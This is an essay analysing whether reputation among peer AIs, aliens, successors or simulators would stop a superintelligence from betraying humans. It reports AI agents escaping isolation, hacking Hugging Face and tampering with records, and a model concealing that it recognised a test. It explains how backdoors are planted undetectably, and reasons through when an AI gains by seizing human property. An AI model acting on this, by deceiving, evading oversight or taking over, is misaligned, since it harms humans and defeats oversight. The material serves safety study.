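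GuardBot never does better than FairBot, and it does worse whenever there are PrudentBots, because it refuses to cooperate with them. A selfish AI would therefore run FairBot and leave other AIs to refuse PrudentBots. If enough AIs did this, GuardBots would become rarer than CooperateBots, and PrudentBot would be the best choice. A stricter GuardBot could also refuse FairBots because they cooperate with PrudentBot, but it would have to make an exception for CooperateBot, which also cooperates with PrudentBot.

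Game theory does not settle which kind of program would prevail. Tennenholtz proves that a program equilibrium can produce any feasible outcome that gives each player at least its threat point, the most it could get if all the others tried to minimize its payoff. If every AI already ran GuardBot, none could gain by switching to PrudentBot unless exploiting humans was worth more than the cooperation it would lose. If every AI ran PrudentBot, one that switched to GuardBot would only hurt itself. Humans' threat point might be close to zero, in which case the theorem also allows outcomes that leave them almost nothing.

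An AI might still choose GuardBot because it cares about humans, even though refusing PrudentBots leaves it worse off. It might also worry about becoming defenceless itself. An AI that can read all its peers today may be unable to read the models that replace them, which would put it in roughly the position humans are in with it now. This is another form of the fear of being next. It gives an AI a reason to support a rule that protects those who cannot read code, but only if it expects later AIs to keep that rule. A superintelligence would not have this reason if it expected to understand every mind it would ever meet.

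### The dealer who is honest with mechanics

Yudkowsky and Soares compare an AI that bargains with humans to a used-car dealer who is honest only with mechanics. In their example, a working car is worth $10,000 to a customer, a broken one is worth nothing, and the dealer asks $8,000 for a car he says works. If the customer were equally likely to get any car on the lot, she should buy as long as more than 80 per cent of them worked. But this dealer saves the working cars for mechanics, so a gullible customer gets a broken one even if 95 per cent of his cars work.

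A mechanic who watches the sale learns that the dealer cheats customers who cannot inspect a car. The mechanic can inspect one, so he has no reason to fear being cheated himself. If he leaves in protest, he gives up a good car at a good price. FairBot is like a mechanic who buys the car anyway, and GuardBot is like one who leaves.

Code inspection benefits selective promise-keepers like the dealer, whom peers might otherwise mistake for opportunists. They can prove that they will keep faith with anyone able to check, and still treat everyone else as they like. Yudkowsky and Soares add that AIs might redesign themselves so that other AIs could easily see that they were trustworthy, but this would not make them any easier for humans to read.

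Gauthier's reasoning gives the same result. In the prison example, honesty is better for a prisoner only if his partner judges him correctly more than three-quarters of the time. If humans could only guess at random whether a superintelligence was honest, an honest one partnered with a human could expect to serve three years, and a treacherous one only two. A superintelligence could then be honest with every peer that judged it accurately enough and still cheat humans because they didn't.

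If humans could foresee how a young AI would decide once it became a superintelligence, they could release it only if it would keep its promise. Yudkowsky and Soares say that even an AI with no sense of honour would then have an incentive to keep its word. They don't think humans can make that prediction, or that the AI could solve the problem by offering them tools to read its mind. People who can't tell whether the AI is honest can't tell whether to trust its tools either.

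## How well could AIs inspect one another?

FairBot and PrudentBot are programs that read each other's code before playing a prisoner's dilemma. This is easy because their opponents are only a few lines long, and the code they read is certain to be the code that plays. A peer inspecting a real superintelligence would have neither advantage. The less it could learn from inspection, the more reason it would have to consider how the superintelligence had treated its humans.

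### Reading a neural network

Today's leading AIs are neural networks, whose behaviour depends mostly on billions of weights and very little on anything an engineer wrote. An AI that received all of another's weights would have complete information about that network but might still be unable to predict what it would do. Assadi describes neural networks as "opaque even to themselves" and thinks they resemble brains more than software that engineers can formally verify. He is not sure that sharing weights would give AIs an advantage over humans, who can scan one another's brains. But he agrees with Filan in his AXRP interview that researchers understand the insides of AIs better than brains.

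Some of those researchers have recently become less ambitious. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to explain fully what happens inside neural networks. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says the team now concentrates more on research that could help with safety immediately or within about 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith et al., 2025) describes a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering at Google DeepMind.

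One of Lindsey's reasons is that an easier method of inspection may be getting worse. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a person or another AI can read it. But Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. OpenAI has also reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

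Other tools work directly on a network's internal activity. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that trains two copies of the model being inspected. One copy learns to describe the model's internal activity in words, and the other learns to reconstruct the activity from the description alone. A description that leaves out too much makes the reconstruction worse, so the descriptions grow more informative during training. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, this method revealed cases where the model believed it was taking a test but did not say so. This matters to a peer because an AI that recognises a test can behave well until the test is over. Lindsey says that such tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

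Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, is more hopeful. He estimates that roughly 90 per cent of the neurons in Qwen3-32B, a language model, have one main job, and that researchers do not yet understand about 2 to 4 per cent. A project he started at OpenAI in 2023 could interpret only about 1.7 per cent of the neurons it examined. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared neurons in retrained models with the same neurons in the originals, which helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. To do the same, a peer would need an earlier version of the superintelligence that it had reason to trust. Even if the peer had a label for every neuron, such as "responds to stories about the Titanic", it would not know whether the whole network would break a promise in fifty years.

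A superintelligence would inspect networks far better than any of these researchers, but the networks would also be far more complicated. The peers with the most to fear would be weaker than the AI they were inspecting.

### Hiding a behaviour from every test

The other AI may also be trying to fool its inspector. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays a company to train a model for deciding on loans. The company plants a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that changes the model's behaviour when an input contains a secret signal. The company can then tell paying customers how to change a few digits of an application so that the model approves it.

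Their first method uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The company adds a component that looks for a valid signature in an application's least important digits and changes the decision if it finds one. An inspector who could only submit applications and see the decisions would have no practical way to find even one application that the altered model treated differently from the original.

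An inspector who could read the weights might notice the extra component, so the second method does not add one. The company follows the agreed training procedure and uses the agreed data, but chooses the random numbers for training so that they contain a hidden pattern. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can distinguish the resulting network from one trained with ordinary random numbers, even when given all the weights and training data. The proof covers only two simple kinds of network, and assumes that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. A superintelligence that found a fast way to solve those problems could detect the backdoor.

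Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) prove a stronger result for some networks with many layers in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*. Their backdoored networks are statistically so close to honestly built ones that even an inspector with unlimited computing power could do little better than guess. The backdoor lets its owner find very different inputs that the network treats as almost the same. But the network's first layer must consist of fixed random numbers, and the later layers must roughly preserve the distances between inputs. Ordinary language models do not meet these conditions. A plan to betray a partner would also be a much more complicated thing to hide.

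Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, 2024) study backdoors because a backdoored model resembles an AI that cooperates when it sees signs that it is in training and stops when those signs are missing. Their inspector only has to notice when an input triggers the backdoor, not find the backdoor in advance. They show that this is feasible for any class of functions that an algorithm can learn efficiently from examples. Under certain cryptographic assumptions, it is not feasible for programs in general, because an attacker can scramble a program so that it still works but nobody can tell how. They think training might produce networks scrambled in a looser sense, though an inspector who could see the whole training process might still have enough information to find the trigger.

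Attackers have less of an advantage when they can plant a backdoor only through the labels on training examples. Kaneko (2026) studies this case in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*. The network has to learn the secret rule from those examples, so an inspector with full access and the same number of examples can learn it too. In tests on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, every effective backdoor could be reconstructed. But the inspector needs examples of inputs that trigger the hidden behaviour, and the result doesn't apply to a superintelligence that edits its own weights directly.

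Past conduct has a second use because inspection needs examples. If a superintelligence betrayed its humans, its peers would have one real example of it breaking its word. They could not work out its whole rule for keeping its word from one case, but they would know where to start looking. They might run a copy of the superintelligence in similar circumstances, with themselves in the humans' place, and watch what happened inside the network.

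### Is this the AI that will act?

A peer might understand a set of weights perfectly and still be wrong about the AI it was dealing with. The superintelligence could hand over an honest network and use a different one to make its decisions. Or it could show the real network but conceal another system that the network consults. Kaneko's result does not apply to models that consult an outside system.

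Bogdanov and colleagues point out that a trainer could use their backdoor as a hidden mark to prove that it had trained a particular network. Checking the mark takes only two inputs and does not require access to the weights. A peer could use such a mark to test whether the network it had inspected was the one now running. But a dishonest AI could send those two inputs to the marked network and everything else to another. To rule that out, the peer would have to monitor the computers themselves, perhaps in thousands of data centres.

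Even if inspectors examine the right network, it can change afterward. An AI that learns from experience is slightly different after every task, and a superintelligence could start retraining itself as soon as it had passed an inspection. Repeated inspections would catch this only if preparing a betrayal took longer than the time between inspections.

### Secrets and long proofs

An AI that hands over its weights lets a rival copy it and search for inputs that make it fail. Assadi makes the related point that negotiating parties may be unable to prove what they can do without giving up a strategic advantage.

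Two AIs might therefore prefer to reveal less. Duclaux and colleagues mention games in which each program sees only a number measuring how similar its opponent is to itself. Cryptographers have zero-knowledge proofs, which can convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Bogdanov and colleagues expect these to work efficiently for their mark of origin, but say they are inefficient in practice for statements in general. "This AI will keep its agreements" would also be much harder to put into mathematical form than a statement about two inputs.

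Proofs also take time to find. Duclaux and colleagues discuss a version of FairBot called DupocBot ("Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation"), which considers only proofs up to *k* characters long. One might expect two DupocBots to defect, because a proof that one will cooperate would have to describe its search, which would include the other's search, and so on, until the proof was longer than *k* characters.

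Two DupocBots nevertheless cooperate if *k* is large enough, as Andrew Critch and colleagues proved in 2022 with a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. This works because a proof can refer to a search without carrying it out. The number one million has only seven digits, so a short proof can state facts about a search through proofs a million characters long.

Finding the proof may still be hopeless without a good idea of where to look. With 50 symbols, there are about 8 × 10<sup>169</sup> possible strings of 100 characters. The AI under inspection could find the proof and hand it over for others to check, which is much quicker than finding one. But someone would still have to state precisely what a network with billions of weights must do to keep an agreement.

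### When language models read each other's programs

An AI could also read another's program and make an informed guess. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposes using language models as approximate interpreters of other players' code.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested how accurate such guesses are. They gave language models 239 programs for playing a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time after the researchers removed comments and informative program names, and 84 per cent after they scrambled every name in the code. Programs that made random choices were harder to predict. Newer models would probably do better, but the programs were much easier to read than a network's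 weights.

In a second experiment, agents based on the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other in ten matches, and could rewrite them after each match. Some agents had instructions to deceive when it would help. These agents made the most attempts to exploit weaknesses in an opponent's code, and only they regularly wrote programs designed mainly to mislead. But they did not do much better than their opponents. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then simulated which kinds of agent would spread through a population. In a coin-collecting game, agents told only to maximise their score took over. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, populations of cooperative agents and populations of deceptive agents were both stable.

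The programs the agents wrote could read an opponent's current code, but they did so most in the first match and later relied more on how the opponent had behaved. This may be partly because, in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a program that copies its opponent's last move does well without reading any code. The agents had not given up inspection altogether, because they could study each other's old programs between matches. Before writing a new program, though, an agent could see only the code its opponent had used in the previous match.

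### Redesigned AIs and treaty AIs

AIs that found one another hard to inspect might redesign themselves to be easier to inspect. Yudkowsky and Soares admit this sounds like a lot of trouble, but think the benefits could be enormous, because AIs able to guarantee their promises could make many deals that are now too risky.

A design that is easier to interpret might not make an AI less capable. Cammarata retrained InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, at the same size and on the same data, but with later design changes that engineers had introduced to help deep networks learn. The share of neurons in the last layer that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to at least 99 per cent.

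But an AI that rebuilds itself could also plant a backdoor. In the 2022 paper by Goldwasser and colleagues, an attacker needs to control only the random numbers used in training. One remedy is for the inspector to supply those numbers, or for several parties to generate them together, while the trainer proves that it followed the agreed procedure. The proof takes considerably more computation than the training. This remedy also helps much less if the trainer is the expert who decides how to build the network.

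Two AIs that could not inspect each other might build a treaty AI to carry out their agreement, designed from the start to be easy to inspect. Assadi finds this the most intriguing proposal for helping AIs coordinate, but he objects that one party could secretly build in a backdoor, and that a less sophisticated party might lack the skill to design the treaty AI or inspect it properly.

The research on backdoors supports the first objection, though building the AI together would leave fewer places to hide one. Both parties could watch the whole training process and choose the random numbers jointly. They might also be able to remove a backdoor without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing germs off one's hands.

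Their simplest example is a program that adds numbers but gives wrong answers to a random 15 per cent of sums. The user picks a random number *u* and asks for (*x* + *u*) + (*y* − *u*) instead of *x* + *y*. The correct answer is the same, but the program now works with random numbers, so it no longer fails every time on particular sums. Repeating this with new values of *u* and taking the most common answer makes a mistake very unlikely. The method depends on the regular structure of addition. Goldwasser and colleagues extend it to several other mathematically regular tasks, but carrying out a treaty between superintelligences is unlikely to have that kind of structure.

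The second objection matters most to weak parties. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that humans probably could not tell a treaty AI that would serve them from one that would cheat them. An AI dealing with a much stronger one might have the same difficulty. It would have to decide whether to trust the stronger AI before they built anything together, and the stronger AI's past conduct might be its best evidence.

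### How much would the record still count?

A peer can combine inspection results with what it knows about past conduct. Suppose again that 70 per cent of superintelligences, the general and selective keepers, would keep their commitments to a strong peer, and the other 30 per cent are opportunists. An inspection passes 99 per cent of the trustworthy AIs and 5 per cent of the untrustworthy ones. Out of 1,000 superintelligences, 693 trustworthy and 15 untrustworthy AIs pass, so a pass raises the peer's estimate of the probability that an AI is trustworthy from 70 per cent to 693/708, or about 98 per cent.

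The peer then learns that the superintelligence betrayed its humans, which, as before, no general keeper would do. In the 20/50/30 mix of general keepers, selective keepers and opportunists, 495 selective keepers and 15 opportunists pass the inspection, so trust falls only to 495/510, or about 97 per cent. Selective keepers are rarer in the 60/10/30 mix. Only 99 of them pass, as do 15 opportunists, and trust falls to 99/114, or about 87 per cent.

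The table shows how much this depends on the quality of the inspection. The third row uses o4-mini's 88 per cent accuracy, on the assumption that it applies equally to trustworthy and untrustworthy AIs.

| Inspection | Trust after a pass | After a pass and a known betrayal, 20/50/30 | After a pass and a known betrayal, 60/10/30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 62.5% | 25% |
| Passes 99% of trustworthy AIs and 50% of others | 82% | 77% | 40% |
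| Passes 88% of trustworthy AIs and 12% of others | 94% | 92% | 71% |
| Passes 99% of trustworthy AIs and 5% of others | 98% | 97% | 87% |
| Perfect | 100% | 100% | 100% |

These figures assume that the inspection result and the record are independent, given whether the superintelligence is trustworthy. So selective keepers must pass as often as general keepers, and a betrayal must not be a sign that an AI is unusually good at fooling inspectors. The second condition could easily fail. If the humans had inspected the superintelligence before they released it, the betrayal would show that it had fooled one set of inspectors. In the 60/10/30 mix, a peer's trust would fall from 98 to 40 per cent if it concluded that half of untrustworthy AIs could pass its inspection, instead of 5 per cent. But humans are probably much easier to fool than another superintelligence, so the peer might learn little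 from their mistake.

How much a fall in trust matters also depends on how much the peer could lose. A deal is worth making if the odds that the other side will keep it are higher than the ratio of the possible loss to the possible gain. After the better inspection, which only 5 per cent of untrustworthy AIs pass, the odds are about 46 to 1. A known betrayal lowers them to 33 to 1 in the 20/50/30 mix and to less than 7 to 1 in the 60/10/30 mix. If the peer would lose ten times as much from a broken deal as it would gain from a kept one, it should still make the deal in the first mix but refuse it in the second.

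Past conduct would therefore remain useful evidence if many untrustworthy AIs could pass inspection. Even after a fairly good inspection, past conduct could determine whether a peer made a risky deal, as long as selective keepers were rare. If selective keepers were common, it would seldom change a strong peer's decision.

Good inspection also weakens a superintelligence's reason to spare its humans. Without such inspection, in the 20/50/30 mix where all the others spare their humans, a superintelligence has reason to do the same if complete trust is worth more than about thirteen times what it gives up. If it expects to pass the better inspection, a betrayal lowers trust by only about 0.8 percentage points, so complete trust must be worth about 120 times what it gives up. In the 60/10/30 mix, the threshold rises from a little over two times to about nine. If sparing humans took only Turchin's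 one-millionth of its resources, even 120 times that would be small. The superintelligence might also have to decide what to do with its humans before it knew how well later peers could inspect it, and it could not undo a betrayal if their inspections turned out to be poor.

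## What happens if one AI has no peers?

Trust and the fear of being mistreated next can restrain a superintelligence only if other powerful AIs exist. A singleton, which has no rival able to challenge it, could break a promise to humans without losing the trust of anyone it needed.

Bostrom notes that when a single state goes bad, other states can limit the damage. They may overtake it, invade it or take in its emigrants, and their example may inspire reformers at home. None of this would help in a bad singleton. He also thinks a singleton could last forever if surveillance and other security technology let it stop every internal challenge. *Paths to singleton*, an outline of possible outcomes, likewise treats a singleton as almost certain to persist, while a multipolar outcome might persist or become a singleton. If so, the audience of other AIs could disappear at any time and would probably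 never return.

A singleton can contain many agents with different goals, though. A democratic world republic would be one example. A moral code that spread to everyone because its followers favoured one another would also be a singleton if it coordinated behaviour across the whole society. Such a code could include GuardBot's rule of refusing to deal with anyone who exploits the defenceless, if every AI followed it. The audience disappears only when no separate agents remain who could reward or punish one another.

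### Rivals, partners and copies

One AI might get far ahead of its rivals. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom calls a lead large enough for complete world domination a decisive strategic advantage. The usual historical comparison is the American monopoly on nuclear weapons in the late 1940s. Walker, in *Superintelligent takeover*, argues that human considerations kept the United States from using that monopoly to form a singleton, and that a dominant AI might face few such barriers. But the American lead may not have been decisive. A commenter on KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a post for readers of Bostrom's book, points out that the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing much of its territory and army and most of its manufacturing, so losing a few cities might not have crippled it.

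Several AIs could also become one by agreement. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest the AIs might fuse their minds to avoid damaging competition, or build a single successor to pursue a combination of their goals. In his book, Bostrom also allows for a singleton that forms late, either by treaty or because a second technological leap puts one AI far ahead.

Or there may be many AIs that were never really separate. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, per day. A model uses roughly 500,000 tokens on a task that would take a human researcher a working day. If expert-level AIs need no more computing power than today's models, one company could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers.

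Whether 20 million copies of an AI would care how the others treat humans depends on what they want. If each wanted property of its own, they would have the usual reasons to watch one another. If they all wanted the universe to contain as many paperclips as possible, none would care which of them owned the wire. A copy that saw another betray humans to make more paperclips would have done the same in its place. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore count any amount of machinery as one AI if it does not seriously compete with itself as it grows.

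An incident at OpenAI in 2026 shows how readily similar agents can start working together. The company had about 1,200 agents working on cybersecurity tests, and each was supposed to be isolated from the others. According to Chan and colleagues, they coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with the records of what they had done. These agents were working on similar tasks, so their cooperation is weak evidence of how AIs with conflicting goals would behave. But it does show that AIs may not be independent witnesses even when there are many of them.

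### An AI that expects to merge

AIs that plan to merge have peers at first, but they all know that they will have none after the merger. Suppose two AIs own 45 units of property each and humans own 10. The AIs expect to build a joint successor that will serve each AI's goals in proportion to the property that AI contributes. If both leave the humans alone until the merger and the successor then takes the humans' property, each AI's goals get 50 units. If one AI seizes the humans' 10 units before the merger, it contributes 55 units, so its goals get 55.

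The AI that seizes the property gains 5 units permanently, while the other AI's distrust can hurt it only until the merger. If distrust reduced its gains from trade by one unit a year, it would come out ahead by seizing the property only if the merger were less than five years away. The date matters here because the gain continues after the merger. If the gain ended then too, a shorter wait would reduce both the gain and the loss.

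The other AI could anticipate this and insist that property taken from humans would not count as a contribution. This would remove the reason to move early, but it would protect only the other AI's share of the successor. The humans would still lose everything afterwards.

A coming merger could also make a good record more valuable. Entrusting one's goals to a joint successor is riskier than any ordinary trade, so an AI that could not fully inspect its partner would want to know how that partner had treated others. Humans might therefore be safest while the AIs were still negotiating. After that, what happened to humans would depend on the goals the AIs gave the successor. If even one of the AIs cared about human survival, it could make that a condition of merging, and the others would have little reason to refuse if keeping humans alive took only Turchin's one-millionth of their resources.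 If none of them cared, their concern for reputation would only have delayed their betrayal of humans until after the merger.

### Sharing out the humans' property

Even without merging, AIs could leave no bystanders if they all agreed to divide the humans' property. Every AI that might have objected would then have a share.

The participants would still learn something about one another, but what they learned might reassure them. An orderly division would be evidence that they keep their agreements with their equals, which matters most to a strong peer. Suppose that, in the 20/50/30 mix of general keepers, selective keepers and opportunists, the general keepers refuse to take part and half of the opportunists try to grab more than their share. Among those that take exactly what they agreed to, there are 50 selective keepers for every 15 opportunists, so a strong peer would put its chance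 of being safe with any one of them at about 77 per cent, up from 70 per cent before the robbery.

The general keepers that stayed out would be the only bystanders left. They could refuse to trade with the others, but they are a fifth of the AIs in this mix, and the rest could trade among themselves.

Assadi doubts that AIs would act together so smoothly. Bargaining theory gives two reasons why even fully rational parties fail to reach agreements. They may hide what they know, and they may be unable to commit to what they will do later. Without such commitments, joining a robbery would be dangerous. If ten AIs robbed the humans, nine of them could later agree to rob the tenth. But AIs that were better at making binding commitments would find it easier to rob the humans together and would have less to fear from each other afterward.

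### How likely is it that one AI pulls ahead?

Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. Humans have organised themselves on an ever larger scale, from hunter-gatherer bands through city-states and nation states to international institutions, and he expects the trend to continue. He gives no date, so his view allows for a long period in which many AIs watch one another. Yudkowsky and Soares call it "a hard call" whether a single AI will dominate. They add that this uncertainty already counts against any plan that depends on several AIs having trouble coordinating.

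Assadi's argument for AI property rights depends on AIs having peers. He accepts that if one AI quickly outgrew everyone else, no other agents would remain to "draw adverse lessons from expropriation". He estimates a 5 to 10 per cent chance of a software intelligence explosion, in which AIs improve AI software faster and faster without needing more chips. He separately gives the same range for human extinction or enslavement.

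His estimate depends on *r*, a number from a model by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Once AIs do all the research, doubling software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. If *r* is above 1, the larger workforce more than makes up for the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, and each doubling comes sooner than the last. If *r* is below 1, each doubling takes longer and progress gradually slows.

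To show what an *r* above 1 could mean, Chan and colleagues average estimates for three fields of AI research and get about 1.4. At that value, each doubling of efficiency would take 76 per cent as long as the one before. If the first took 4.5 months, the ninth would be complete after about 17 months, and progress would by then be more than ten times as fast as at the start. If *r* were 0.7, each doubling would take about 23 per cent longer than the last.

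Assadi thinks *r* has recently been about as likely to be above 1 as below it. He thinks an explosion is much less likely than that, because past progress also relied on more chips and more data every year. During an explosion, the supply of chips would be roughly fixed and AIs would have to produce their own data.

Chan and colleagues use more recent estimates from Ho and Whitfill (2025), *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. These are higher, with central values between 1.2 and 1.9, though in two of the three fields the 90 per cent range includes values below 1. Ho and Whitfill blame the disagreement among experts on flawed data and models. Chan and colleagues agree with Assadi that *r* would probably be lower if the supply of chips stopped growing. Nobody knows how much lower, because it is unclear whether small experiments can show what will work in the largest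 models. If experiments have to grow along with those models, the limited data suggest that software alone could not sustain an explosion.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask whether AI progress has already begun to accelerate. They measure AI capability with an index that combines many benchmarks. For progress to keep accelerating without more chips or human researchers, each extra point on the index would have to make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude had made them about four times as productive. Claude models had gained 16 points since February 2025, so this comes to roughly 9 per cent a point, and Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is very likely too high. They conclude that AI's contribution to AI research is not yet large enough to sustain the acceleration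 by itself, but is growing.

Opinion is just as divided. In a 2025 survey, the median estimate of the chance that growth in effective computing power would triple in speed by 2029 was 20 per cent among experts and 8 per cent among expert forecasters. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 and found that academics were more sceptical about explosive growth than staff at the leading companies. Since then, by Anthropic's count, the share of its research and development that AIs completed with only high-level human supervision has risen from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. Assadi's 5 to 10 per cent now looks low, though it could still be right if a shortage of chips slows AI researchers as much as he expects.

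### What a four-month lead is worth

An intelligence explosion would not necessarily produce a single dominant AI, since several companies' AIs might improve rapidly at the same time. Chan and colleagues cite a May 2026 estimate that open models, whose weights anyone can download, were four months behind the best closed ones. With a gap that small, rivals seem able to catch up with any present AI.

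But a four-month lead could come to matter much more. At the start of Chan and colleagues' 17-month example, a rival four months behind has less than one doubling of software efficiency to make up. If the rival follows the leader's path four months later, it will have made between four and five doublings when the leader completes its ninth, and the leader's software will be more than 20 times as efficient as the rival's.

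That would still be a long way from ruling the world. In the discussion of Bostrom's book, one participant argued that a project might only need to outmatch a well-chosen part of the world, such as its armies. Paul Christiano replied that a project with a billion-dollar budget could become 1,000 times as productive and still be smaller than the world's militaries. Even a 10,000-fold increase would give it only a modest fraction of the world's output. But AI companies now spend far more than a billion dollars. Chan and colleagues also warn that a state could turn a modest lead into a decisive one in cyberspace.

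The gap between released models may also differ from the gap between the most advanced systems. Seventeen of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed expected companies or governments to increasingly keep their most advanced research systems for internal use. Many thought that releasing these systems would help competitors, or that the chips would be more valuable for research. Others thought companies would have to release them to satisfy investors. If the 17 are right, a superintelligence could surpass all its peers before most people knew it existed.

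### When would the peers have to exist?

Peers can restrain an AI from betraying humans only if they exist when it is able to do so and it expects them to matter afterwards. A young AI may have many equals, but humans can still shut it down, which is enough to explain its good behaviour. A few months later, it might be strong enough to betray humans and expect to outgrow every other AI within the year. Even if a hundred peers saw the betrayal, their distrust would do it almost no harm.

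An AI would rarely be certain of winning, however. In the 20/50/30 mix without inspection, complete trust has to be worth about thirteen times what an AI gives up by sparing its humans. If the AI thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that it will soon have no peers, trust matters in only one case out of ten, so it has to be worth about 133 times as much as the AI gives up. Even then, if sparing humans takes one-millionth of the AI's resources, trust only has to be worth about 0.013 per cent of them. Trust could not justify a promise to give humans a tenth of the universe, even if the AI were sure of having peers forever, because trust would have to be worth more than the whole universe.

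An AI might pass this test and still betray the humans once it had beaten its last rival, if it lost very little by behaving well for a few more months. An AI that was alone from the start might spare them to impress rivals it expected later. But Bostrom points out that an agency with a decisive lead could use that lead to stop others from catching up, and it would probably rather do that than depend on their good opinion.

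## Could distant, future or simulated observers serve as the audience?

A singleton, an AI that no rival can challenge, can stop new rivals from emerging in the region it controls. But it has no power over a civilisation in another galaxy or anyone who might be simulating its world, and it may one day build a successor more capable than itself. If any of these would treat it better for having spared the humans who made it, it could have a selfish reason to spare them even after beating every other AI on Earth.

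Nobody has shown that distant, future or simulated observers exist. Writers who appeal to them argue that keeping humans alive would take such a small share of a superintelligence's resources that even a remote chance of a reward could justify it. Whether they are right depends partly on what each kind of observer could find out and do.

### Alien civilisations

In his message to future AIs, Turchin describes a universal deal in which minds that have never met, including aliens, preserve one another's values. He says the aliens would take an AI's treatment of humans as evidence of its benevolence. proto.life's *5 Ways to Save Humanity from a Malicious AI* reports his view that alien AIs will judge the AI from Earth by how it behaved in earlier dealings. Miller and colleagues make a similar argument in their 2023 letter, adding that the aliens might be biological and that living humans could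 serve as ambassadors to them.

Miller and colleagues suggest that aliens could have picked up radio signals from Earth, and might then be able to tell the original humans from replacements that the AI made later. The AI could never catch up with the signals to erase them, because they travel at the speed of light. But they would show only that humans had once existed. *What can we say about the cosmic host*, a 2026 critique of an argument by Bostrom, points out that civilisations may meet only at the borders of the regions they control, where neither can easily verify what happens deep inside the other's territory. An AI could therefore keep a few contented humans at the border after killing all the rest.

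Aliens who could read the AI's code would have less need of its record with humans, as would other AIs on Earth that could read it. The record would matter most to aliens who could neither inspect the AI nor retaliate against it, because they would be safe only if it kept its commitments even to those who couldn't enforce them. But an AI that much stronger than the aliens might not need their trust to take what it wanted from them.

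Some aliens might not react. *What can we say about the cosmic host* describes civilisations that hide because they fear attack, that sleep for billions of years until a colder universe makes computing more efficient, or that refuse on principle to interfere with others. Turchin also considers whether aliens may already be in the solar system, watching humans as if in a zoo. They would see what the AI did and might be able to punish it immediately, but he thinks the chance that they are here is less than 1 per cent. He adds that any that are here evidently don't care about individual human lives, since people still die.

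### Later and stronger AIs

A successor would know much more about the AI than any alien would, because it might inherit the AI's complete records. It could also do whatever it liked to the AI. Miller and colleagues warn the superintelligence that it will have imperfect control over agents it sends far away, because orders cannot travel faster than light. Those agents might develop other goals and become a danger to it. Sparing humans would help establish a rule that agents do not eliminate their creators.

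However, a successor would have a selfish reason to follow the rule and reward its maker for being kind to a third party only if it expected to have stronger successors of its own. The fear of obsolescence depends on the same condition.

Turchin argues that an AI also has reason to think about successors because it may be one itself. An AI that wants to build a more capable version of itself worries, as humans do, that the new version might turn on its maker. He expects it to test each new version in a simulation and switch off any that harm their apparent creators. The new version would not know who had really made it, so a young AI that sees only humans around it cannot rule out that they are stand-ins for a parent AI. Turchin thinks the parent would want the new AI to be benevolent even without an audience, and would look for this in how it treated the weak.

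But a parent AI might not want its child to be kind to creators in general. A paperclip maximizer would want a child that made as many paperclips as possible, even if that meant scrapping the parent for its metal. The parent could test directly for paperclip production, and a child that killed simulated humans to make more paperclips might pass.

### The operators of a simulation

The operators of a simulation could see everything an AI did, and perhaps what it thought, and could end its world at any moment. In 2007, Rolf Nelson proposed using this possibility as a deterrent. According to Turchin, Nelson publicly promised that if humans built a friendly AI, it would copy the rogue AI they might have built instead and test the copy in a simulation. If the copy destroyed humanity there, the friendly AI would turn it off. A real rogue AI that knew of the promise could not be sure it wasn't the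 copy.

Nelson also made a promise whose content he left open. In 2050 he would ask the friendly AI which promise, made in 2007, would have done most to make a rogue AI of 2040 behave well. He would then act as if he had made that one. Turchin objects that a rogue AI may doubt that Nelson will ever have a friendly AI to ask. His own version requires only that one friendly AI exist somewhere in the universe. If it controlled a galaxy, it could run billions of simulations of every plausible rogue AI. Turchin also suggests nesting simulations to an unknown depth, so that an AI that broke out of one might only reach the next.

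Stephen Holler, a physicist at Fordham University, tells proto.life that an AI that knew humans were just code would have no compelling reason not to destroy them. This is a fair reply to an appeal to the AI's conscience, but it doesn't account for the operators' power to turn the AI off. A bigger problem is that the threat of being turned off may not deter the AI, since an AI that wants real paperclips loses nothing when the operators end a simulation where it could only make simulated ones.

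Nate Soares has another objection to threats. He expects a sophisticated AI to ignore anyone who sets out to harm it for not complying, because giving in would attract more threats.

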